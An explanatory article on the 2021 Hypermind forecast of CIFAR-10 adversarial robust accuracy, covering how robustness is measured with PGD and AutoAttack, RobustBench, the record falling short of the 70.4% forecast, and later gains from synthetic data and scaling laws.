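# The 2021 Hypermind Forecast of Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10, and Why Progress Fell Short of It

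## What the question measured: robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers often measure it on image classifiers, using test sets such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best robustness score on CIFAR-10 in June of each of the next four years. They forecast 70.4% for June 2022, and the result was 66.6%. Nobody can compute a model's robustness exactly, and many published scores have turned out to be far too high.

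### The images and the attack

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10 in 2009. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, and the training set has the other 50,000. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier takes that list and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right.

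An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer they had chosen. The changes were nearly invisible, but the network labelled a row of altered pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while crafted changes roughly one-sixteenth as large left none.

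In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why such small changes matter. Much of what a network does is close to multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose an attacker shifts each of *n* inputs by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size *m*, the sum moves by ε*mn*, whereas random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and the customary ε of 8/255, the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight.

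### The budget and the formula

An attacker free to change anything could paint a truck over the frog, so the test needs a limit. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255 of the brightness range for each colour value of each pixel. In mathematical terms, the limit applies to the ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") of the perturbation δ, which is simply the largest change to any one value:

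$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

The norm ignores how many values change. All 3,072 may move by the full amount at once.

The budget is eight levels on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. A purple pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can become anything between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208), which is still purple. Even if the attacker uses only whole levels, each value has 17 possible settings, so a typical image has about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted variants. Researchers chose the budget so that none of these variants should change what the picture shows.

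Robust accuracy, in its ideal form, is the share of test images for which no permitted perturbation spoils the correct answer. For a classifier *f* and test images *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ:

$$\text{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \mathbf{1}\left[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255} \right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails, and a single variant that fools the classifier makes it fail. Because the permitted perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The natural floor is 10% rather than zero. A classifier that answered "cat" to every image would score 10% on both measures, because no attack could change its answer.

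### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Nobody can check 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants of each image, and there is no general shortcut. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means roughly that every known method can take impractically long. Testers therefore attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly.

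The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction in which a small change most increases the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. From a random starting point within the budget, PGD moves every value a small step in its harmful direction, clips any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

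Here α is the step size, *L* the loss and Π the clipping.

If PGD finds an altered version of an image that the model misclassifies, the model is certainly not robust on that image. If PGD fails, the model may be robust there or the attack may have been too weak, but the score counts the image as robust either way. The measured figure can therefore be too high but never too low. The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, gives an example with 50 images, 46 of which the model classified correctly before any attack. Measured robust accuracy was 58% under a simple PGD attack, 54% under a better version, and 52% after a further attack on the images the model still classified correctly.

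Certified methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is usually far below the true value, but one model on the RobustBench leaderboard, trained for certification, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

### Broken defences and a standard test

The upper bound matters because many published papers used weak attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on making the gradient useless. One common design cleaned up the image before classification with an operation that had no usable derivative, so PGD had no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step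 as normal but computed the gradient as if the step did nothing. This gave a good enough direction because the cleaned image hardly differed from the original. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed that thirteen newer defences could all be circumvented with well-known tools, even though almost all of them had come with an adaptive evaluation. Surviving any number of attacks doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because a single working attack is enough to refute the claim.

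Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with the same settings for every model, which leaves authors nothing to tune badly:

- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, and whenever too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. The "CE" stands for cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
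- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss. The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a model is extremely confident, and multiplying all its scores by a large constant produces such confidence without changing a single answer. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides one gap between class scores by another, so the constant cancels. The attack aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
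- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that make the model's answer worse.

The attacks run one after another, each only on the images that earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

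AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable. However, Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated procedure can replace an attack designed for a specific defence, and Croce and Hein themselves propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

### Adversarial training

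One defence has held up through all of this. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it with a cheap one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has built on, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

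$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to image *x*, with label *y*, that produces the highest loss given the model's current weights θ. The expectation 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over the data. The minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that make this average as small as possible.

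In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For their CIFAR-10 model, Mądry and colleagues took a batch of training images, moved each to a random point within its budget of eight brightness levels from the original, and ran seven PGD steps of two levels each, staying within that budget. They then updated the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels, and attacked the next batch using the updated model. With seven attack steps per weight update, this takes roughly eight times the gradient computation of ordinary training.

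Danskin's theorem supports using this procedure to solve the problem in the formula when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, so the evidence that the procedure works is experimental. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests that PGD gets close to the highest loss that gradient-based attacks can find, though a rare point with a much higher loss could still exist.

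Training had to use a strong attack, because networks trained on one-step attacks at this budget learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. The networks also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image. The best CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

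Athalye and colleagues also attacked this defence and could not invalidate its claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but adds that its protection does not extend to other kinds of perturbation and that it reduces clean accuracy.

### RobustBench

The answer to the question in Steinhardt's contest came from RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget, which at the time held 98 robust models published from 2018 to 2024.

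The leaderboard accepts only models that in general have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer to the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and no standard test evaluates them reliably. An entry also needs a public paper, and its authors must share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Entries without a shared model can be listed temporarily as unverified. Independent testing matters even when researchers are careful. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, used a quarter of the test images, and reported scores about half a point above the leaderboard's.

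Two columns give robust accuracy. The AutoAttack column holds the result of the standard test. The "best known" column, which determines the ranking, holds the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation, including attacks that outsiders devise for a specific model. A warning appears when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it should not do better than attacks that do, and such a drop suggests that something in the model is obstructing the gradient.

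These four entries from RobustBench give a sense of the scale:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The ordinary network classifies 9,478 of the 10,000 test images correctly, but AutoAttack makes it misclassify all of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore 0%, below the 10% of the classifier that always answers "cat". The model from Mądry and colleagues classifies 8,714 images correctly without an attack and 4,404, about half as many, under AutoAttack.

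The columns differ in the other two rows. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence designed to disrupt gradients, reported 52.4%. AutoAttack cut this to 18.50% and raised the warning, and restarting Square Attack from 30 random points cut it to 7.40%. Stable Neural ODE lost its seven points when testers attacked it with adversarial examples made against the older model it was built on. It ranks sixteenth, but would rank fifth on its AutoAttack score. The seven-point drop is nearly twice the 3.8 points by which the June 2022 result missed the forecast.

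## The contest, the forecast and the June 2022 result

### Four benchmarks and four dates

The 70.4% forecast came from a contest that ran on Hypermind under the name Arising Intelligence. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, describes the design and the first results. Forecasters predicted the best performance that anyone would have reached by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks:

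- MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from high-school to professional level
- Something Something v2, a video recognition dataset
- robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Two further questions were about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. The contest opened in August 2021 and took forecasts until the end of September, so forecasters answered the June 2022 questions nine or ten months ahead. In forecasting, "resolution" means settling a question using a stated source on a stated date.

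Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four dates, with more of the money on the later ones. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants. They submitted probability distributions, which show how likely the forecaster thinks each possible result is. The point forecast is the central value of such a distribution, and the 90% credible interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result. The 70.4% was the participants' collective point forecast.

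### Paying for honest probabilities

Platforms like Hypermind typically pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting exactly what they believe. The simplest example is the quadratic rule for yes-or-no questions, which squares the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and treats the answer as a penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the CIFAR-10 record will pass 70% by June 2022:

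| Reported probability | Penalty if it does | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the lowest expected penalty. This would not be true if the penalty were the plain gap, without squaring. The average penalty would then be 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

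The logarithmic rule is a common way to score numerical forecasts. It rewards forecasters according to the height of their probability curve at the true result. If two forecasters had bell-shaped curves centred on 70.4%, with standard deviations of two and four points, the wider curve would be about 1.9 times as high at 66.6%, so the less confident forecaster would score better. Had the result been exactly 70.4%, the narrower curve would have been twice as high. The rule therefore rewards forecasters for judging their own uncertainty correctly as well as for centring their curve near the result.

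A contest like this is only nearly proper because the prize pool is fixed, so one person's winnings depend on how the others score. In the extreme case, where only the top scorer wins anything, a forecaster who agrees with everyone else does better to submit a bold forecast and hope to be the only one who is right.

### The four results

| Benchmark | Point forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) | 90% credible interval |
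|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | missed |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | missed |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | contained the result |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | contained the result |

The MATH forecast was the worst by a wide margin. The record was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected it to rise by about six points, but it rose by 43. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%.

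CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast, but the miss was much milder than those on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt puts the MATH and MMLU results in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2 results were somewhat in the tails, but at values the forecasters had considered at least reasonably possible. If the CIFAR-10 interval left equal chances on either side, as such intervals usually do, the forecasters had given at least a 5% chance to a result of 66.6% or lower. For a normal distribution centred on 70.4%, that requires a standard deviation of at least 2.3 points.

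The four forecasts look overconfident as a set. If the 90% intervals were wide enough and the questions were independent, the chance of two or more misses in four would be about 5%. The questions were probably not independent, since better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, which makes the evidence weaker. All the evidence of overconfidence comes from those two benchmarks.

The 50.3% result on MATH appeared on the day the questions resolved, which Steinhardt understood to be a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%. If the questions had resolved a day earlier, on June 29, results on two of the four benchmarks would have fallen short of their forecasts, and MATH would have had the larger shortfall.

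### A record that did not move

The 66.6% result came from a network that Rebuffi and colleagues published in March 2021, which RobustBench lists with a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. The network had held the record for five months when the contest opened, and it still held it when the first questions resolved. The forecasters expected a gain of 3.84 points, or 384 more of the 10,000 test images classified correctly under attack, but there was no gain.

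Zero improvement was also close to the worst possible result. The record could fall only if somebody found a stronger attack on the leading model, so the June 2022 result of 66.56% was effectively the minimum.

Steinhardt does not explain how the forecasters reached 70.4%, though the post lists trend extrapolation among the techniques that professional forecasters use. What follows is a reconstruction of what that technique would have given them, and not their known method. The natural starting point is the model that Carmon and colleagues published in May 2019, with a robust accuracy of 59.53%. From there to March 2021 the record rose 7.03 points in 22 months. Continuing at the same pace for the 15 months to June 2022 gives:

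$$66.56 + 15 \times \frac{66.56 - 59.53}{22} \approx 71.4$$

A forecaster could also have measured the trend up to August 2021, when the record was still 66.56%, thereby including the five months without progress. The slope is then 7.03 points in 27 months, and ten more months at that pace lead to 69.2%. The forecast of 70.4% lies between the two extrapolations, a little above the midpoint, so a steady trend is enough to explain it without special optimism about robustness.

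Both lines are weak because the record hadn't risen steadily. No leaderboard model published before October 2020 beat Carmon and colleagues by much more than a point. A model published that month reached 65.87%, which accounts for 6.3 of the seven points in the trend. The step to 66.56% in March 2021 was much smaller, and extending only the pace between those last two models would have given a forecast of 68.6%.

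Because the record moves in jumps, a forecast should give a lot of weight to the chance of no change at all. Before the contest, there were two notable new records in 22 months. If such records arrived at random at that rate, the probability of a ten-month stretch without one would be about 40%. This model is crude and based on two events, but it suggests that an unchanged record was an ordinary outcome and that a smooth curve centred on 70.4% described the possibilities poorly. A better forecast would have had a tall spike at 66.56% and a spread of higher values for the case where somebody made progress.

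### The entry that could have reversed the result

The shortfall also depended on which RobustBench figure counted. Stable Neural ODE's AutoAttack score of 71.28% is 0.9 points above the forecast for June 2022, but its "best known" figure of 64.20% is below the record it appeared to beat.

According to RobustBench, this defence was built on the record-holding model from Rebuffi and colleagues. Under AutoAttack alone, the added component seemed to improve robustness by 4.7 points. When the evaluation also included adversarial examples made against the older model, the new model was 2.4 points less robust than the older one.

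Steinhardt's figure of 66.6% fits either column, because the model from Rebuffi and colleagues has 66.58% in the AutoAttack column and 66.56% in the best known column. The leaderboard also gives no date for the correction. The question may have used the best known figure, or Stable Neural ODE may not have been on the list in June 2022. The question can't have been resolved from the AutoAttack column with that entry present, because the answer would then have been 71.3%.

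The best known figure is the right one for judging robustness, and by that measure the forecast was 3.8 points too high. This was the only benchmark in the contest to fall short of its forecast. Someone who chose the column less carefully could have counted a defence that made its model worse, and concluded that all four benchmarks beat their forecasts.

### How far to trust the forecasters

A missed forecast is informative only if the forecast was a good one, and there are several reasons to doubt that this one was. One is that forecasters had little financial incentive. Steinhardt calculates that the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. The June 2022 questions paid less than that because later dates carried larger prizes, and only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 went to the 2022 round. Split evenly over six questions and 60 to 70 people, that is seven or eight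 dollars each for predicting the CIFAR-10 record. For that amount, a forecaster could reasonably have just extrapolated from past records.

Another problem was that Hypermind's interface capped the standard deviation on some questions, which could force forecasters to submit narrower distributions than they believed in. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his predictions, commented under Steinhardt's post that he had complained about the cap in his notes on MMLU at the time. He gave a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the group's. He thought the cap made little difference for MATH, where the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. He also wanted to combine several curves into one forecast, as the rival platform Metaculus allows, but Hypermind's interface didn't support this,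 which would also have ruled out the spike at 66.56%.

None of this explains much of the CIFAR-10 miss. A cap on the standard deviation affects the width of a forecast far more than its centre, and the result was inside the interval anyway. A looser cap would have widened the interval but could have left the point forecast at 70.4%. Another participant later recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record next to each question and suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters down towards it. On CIFAR-10, such a pull would have improved the forecast, which was too high.

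It is also uncertain how skilled the forecasters were. In the July 2022 post, Steinhardt largely defended them. They had expected faster progress than Steinhardt had, and Steinhardt believed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse still. As a check, Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast MATH performance in 2026. Samotsvety worked without Hypermind's interface limits but was also surprised by the pace of progress, as the 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at around the 75th percentile of its 2026 forecast. Steinhardt later became more critical of the Hypermind group, commenting that they had not seemed especially good at questions about AI, or else had not tried hard enough.

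Those checks concerned the benchmarks where progress was faster than expected. Steinhardt describes no second forecast for CIFAR-10, so there is no similar reason to think that better-paid or more specialised forecasters would have missed in the same direction. The only available comparison, with Lifland's forecasts, suggests they might not have. Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks. This made his forecasts worse than the crowd's on MATH and MMLU, where he missed badly, but on CIFAR-10 he differed from the crowd in the right direction.

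The forecasts underestimated progress in capabilities and overestimated it in robustness, and a single habit could have produced both errors. Someone who expects every benchmark to improve at a moderate, steady pace will guess too low when a record jumps and too high when it doesn't change. The reconstruction above is consistent with this explanation for CIFAR-10, although it can't show what the forecasters were thinking.

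### The forecasts for later years

The contest also produced CIFAR-10 forecasts for June 2023, 2024 and 2025, but Steinhardt's July 2022 post shows them only as points on a chart, without numbers. The post does give numbers for MATH, for which the group had predicted 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Lifland's written commentary also focuses on other questions, so these accounts lack the exact values needed to score the later CIFAR-10 forecasts properly.

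Steinhardt soon concentrated on the two benchmarks with the largest surprises, MATH and MMLU. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, posted two weeks later, gives Steinhardt's own predictions for both. A workshop talk that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), returned to the contest because of MATH. The second annual review, in August 2023, again scored only MATH and MMLU, which Steinhardt called the most notable of the four benchmarks, and did not cover robustness. Hypermind's forecasters had once more guessed far too low on MMLU, but this time the MATH result was within their range.

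Other accounts also covered only part of the contest. Planned Obsolescence described it as a competition about MATH and MMLU, and used it as evidence that experts had underestimated progress in language models. That selection is fair for an article on language models, but it leaves out that the same forecasters had overestimated progress on another benchmark.

Steinhardt's posts on the forum LessWrong, under the username jsteinhardt, include no third annual review up to March 2025, and no later title mentions CIFAR-10 or robustness. Steinhardt therefore appears to have publicly compared the robustness forecast with the result only for June 2022.

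## How the record moved from 2021 to 2026, and why slowly

### Three new records

The CIFAR-10 record did not change during the contest's first year, then rose three times in 2023 and 2024. The latest gain came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the month each paper first appeared online and the best known robust accuracy from RobustBench.

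| First posted | Model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 92.23% | real |
| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic |
| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

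Bartoldson and colleagues still led in April 2026, and according to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024.

On June 30, 2023, the contest's second resolution date, the record was therefore 70.69%. For 2024, the record was 73.71% if a posted paper was enough, since Bartoldson and colleagues had posted theirs in April. If the model had to be on the leaderboard, the record was possibly 71.07%, the figure that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) still gave as the leaderboard's record on June 9 in *MeanSparse*. On June 30, 2025, the record was 73.71%. Only the June 2022 forecast has a published number to compare with these. The record passed that number, 70.4%, in February 2023, about seven months late.

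The record gained 7.15 points in the 22 months from June 2022 to April 2024, almost the same as the 7.03 points it had gained in the 22 months before March 2021. The comparison slightly favors the later period, which starts at the end of a long pause. Still, it suggests that the forecasters misjudged the timing of the next burst more than its size. The pace did not last. If the record had kept its earlier pace from March 2021 onward, it would have reached nearly 83% by June 2025.

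### From real photographs to synthetic images

Adversarial training has to teach a network the right answer for every permitted variant of a picture, and 50,000 training pictures are few for that purpose. Rebuffi and colleagues set the 2021 record by adding real photographs from outside CIFAR-10 and by using augmentation, or making new training images from old ones. They used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

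The alternative was to use synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The best model without extra data scored 57.14% in October 2020. Rebuffi and colleagues raised this to 64.58% in March 2021 with a million synthetic images, and Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% later that year with 100 million. The gap to the overall record shrank from 8.7 points to 2.0 and then to 0.5. The last gain did not change the contest's figure, because 66.10% was still just below the overall record of 66.56%.

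Wang and colleagues then broke the overall record with images from a better diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. On RobustBench, the same 28-layer network scored 60.73% with one million synthetic images, 63.38% with 100 million, and 67.31% with 20 million from the better generator. The hundredfold increase in quantity added 2.7 points. Better images, along with whatever else Wang and colleagues changed in training, added another 3.9 points with a fifth as many images. With the better images, the network also beat the 70-layer one that had held the record in June 2022.

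Other ideas helped much less. Peng and colleagues redesigned the 70-layer network, kept the number of synthetic images at 50 million, and gained 0.38 points. A new loss function, published in 2024, raised the 28-layer network's score by 0.42 points.

### MeanSparse and the stronger attack

The leaderboard's AutoAttack column contains a higher figure than 73.71%, and it belongs to MeanSparse. Amini and colleagues took networks that had already been through adversarial training and put a filter in front of every activation function, the simple operation that reshapes the numbers passing from one layer to the next. Those numbers come in groups called channels. For each channel, the filter uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set, and changes a value *a* as follows:

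$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant α sets the filter's width. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information but that an attacker can exploit them. The method needs no retraining, and collecting the statistics for the network from Peng and colleagues took 102 seconds. The filter raised that network's AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08% and hardly changed its clean accuracy. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues scored 75.28% with the filter.

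Near the mean, however, the filter's output doesn't change with its input, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues knew this would interfere with training, which is one reason they added the filter afterwards. The zero gradient also obstructs gradient attacks, but the approximation Athalye and colleagues used against earlier defences gets around this. RobustBench reports that AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, adapted in this way, cut the two networks' robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%. Compared with the same networks without the filter, apparent gains of 1.6 and 1.0 points became losses of 0.6 and 2.1, much as had happened with Stable Neural ODE. *VanillaBench*, which relies on the AutoAttack column, still names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

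The same caution applies to a more recent result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports 76.4% robust accuracy for the network from Bartoldson and colleagues with a new final stage, which classifies an image by its distance from a typical representative of each class. The original network scored 74.1% under the same attacks, and the change lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new stage includes an abrupt step that defeats ordinary gradient attacks, so the author attacked it through smoother substitute models. The representatives also depend partly on which other images the model is classifying at the same time, which fits poorly with the leaderboard's rule that a model must always give the same answer to the same input. The leaderboard has no entry for this model, so the 76.4% rests on the author's own attacks.

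### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve the problem. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, to the results of many training runs. The runs used eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights), and 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They rarely trained a network on the same image more than once.

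They also varied the quality of the generated images. They made seven datasets with three generators, running one of them with five different numbers of steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The datasets' FIDs ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. The experiments took more than 230 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

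For a network with *N* parameters trained on *D* images, one of their formulas can be written as:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

The loss *L* combines errors on unaltered and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that remains however large both become, and better images lower it. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. (The ε here is an exponent and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

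Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the formula's constants to 40 runs on the best images and used three more datasets to fit the two exponents for image quality. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two datasets they had held back. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, so they built a second formula that could handle those too. The two formulas led to similar conclusions.

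The fit also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the network and the data. With perfect images, the best network size grows as the 0.48 power of computation and the best dataset size as the 0.52 power. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about three times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the poorest images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the dataset. Most of the extra computation should then go into the network, because adding more poor images helps little.

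By this standard, Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues matched that network's robustness with 20% less training computation. With the full budget, their network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million. Another network, trained on no real CIFAR-10 images, scored 71.7%. Training the record network took over 10²¹ operations and used 500 million synthetic images, drawn with repeats from a set of 300 million.

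### A ceiling near 90%

The last term of the formula is the loss that would remain at any scale. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with perfect images, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Because this is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as the record run used, the extrapolation could be badly wrong. Diminishing returns from the present method are a safer prediction, because they already appear in the measured runs.

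To test whether the ceiling might be real, three people and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the paper's best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they also got right the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

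The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, which suggests that the attack changed what they showed, although it moved no colour value by more than eight levels. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

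This was a small test, and the three people were members of the research team. They also got more than one in ten of the same pictures wrong without any attack, so the perturbations did not cause all their mistakes. But AutoAttack targeted the network, not the people. An attack designed against human viewers would presumably fool them more often and bring human robust accuracy below 90%. Since the measured accuracy could be too low or too high, the close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

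Even so, the test changes what counts as a good score. The record is 26.3 points short of 100%. About 7.3 of those points were lost on images that may no longer have a recognisable right answer, and the other 19 on errors with images that people can still classify. Larger training runs would reduce those errors slowly. Better generators would help too, but the best one in the study already had an FID of 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that substantial progress needs more efficient training methods and better network designs. They also want attacks that produce only valid images.

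### What held the record back

Steinhardt gives no technical reason for the shortfall, so explanations have to come from research on robustness. The explanation with the strongest evidence is the need for more data. RobustBench lists the same 70-layer design at 57.14% without added images, 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images, and 70.69% with 50 million better ones. Data may also explain the timing, because EDM, the diffusion model behind the 2023 record, did not appear until 2022, a year after the forecast. This is an inference from the dates, and no one has measured it. Since EDM appeared, researchers have been able to generate as many images as they want, and the harder problem is paying to train on them.

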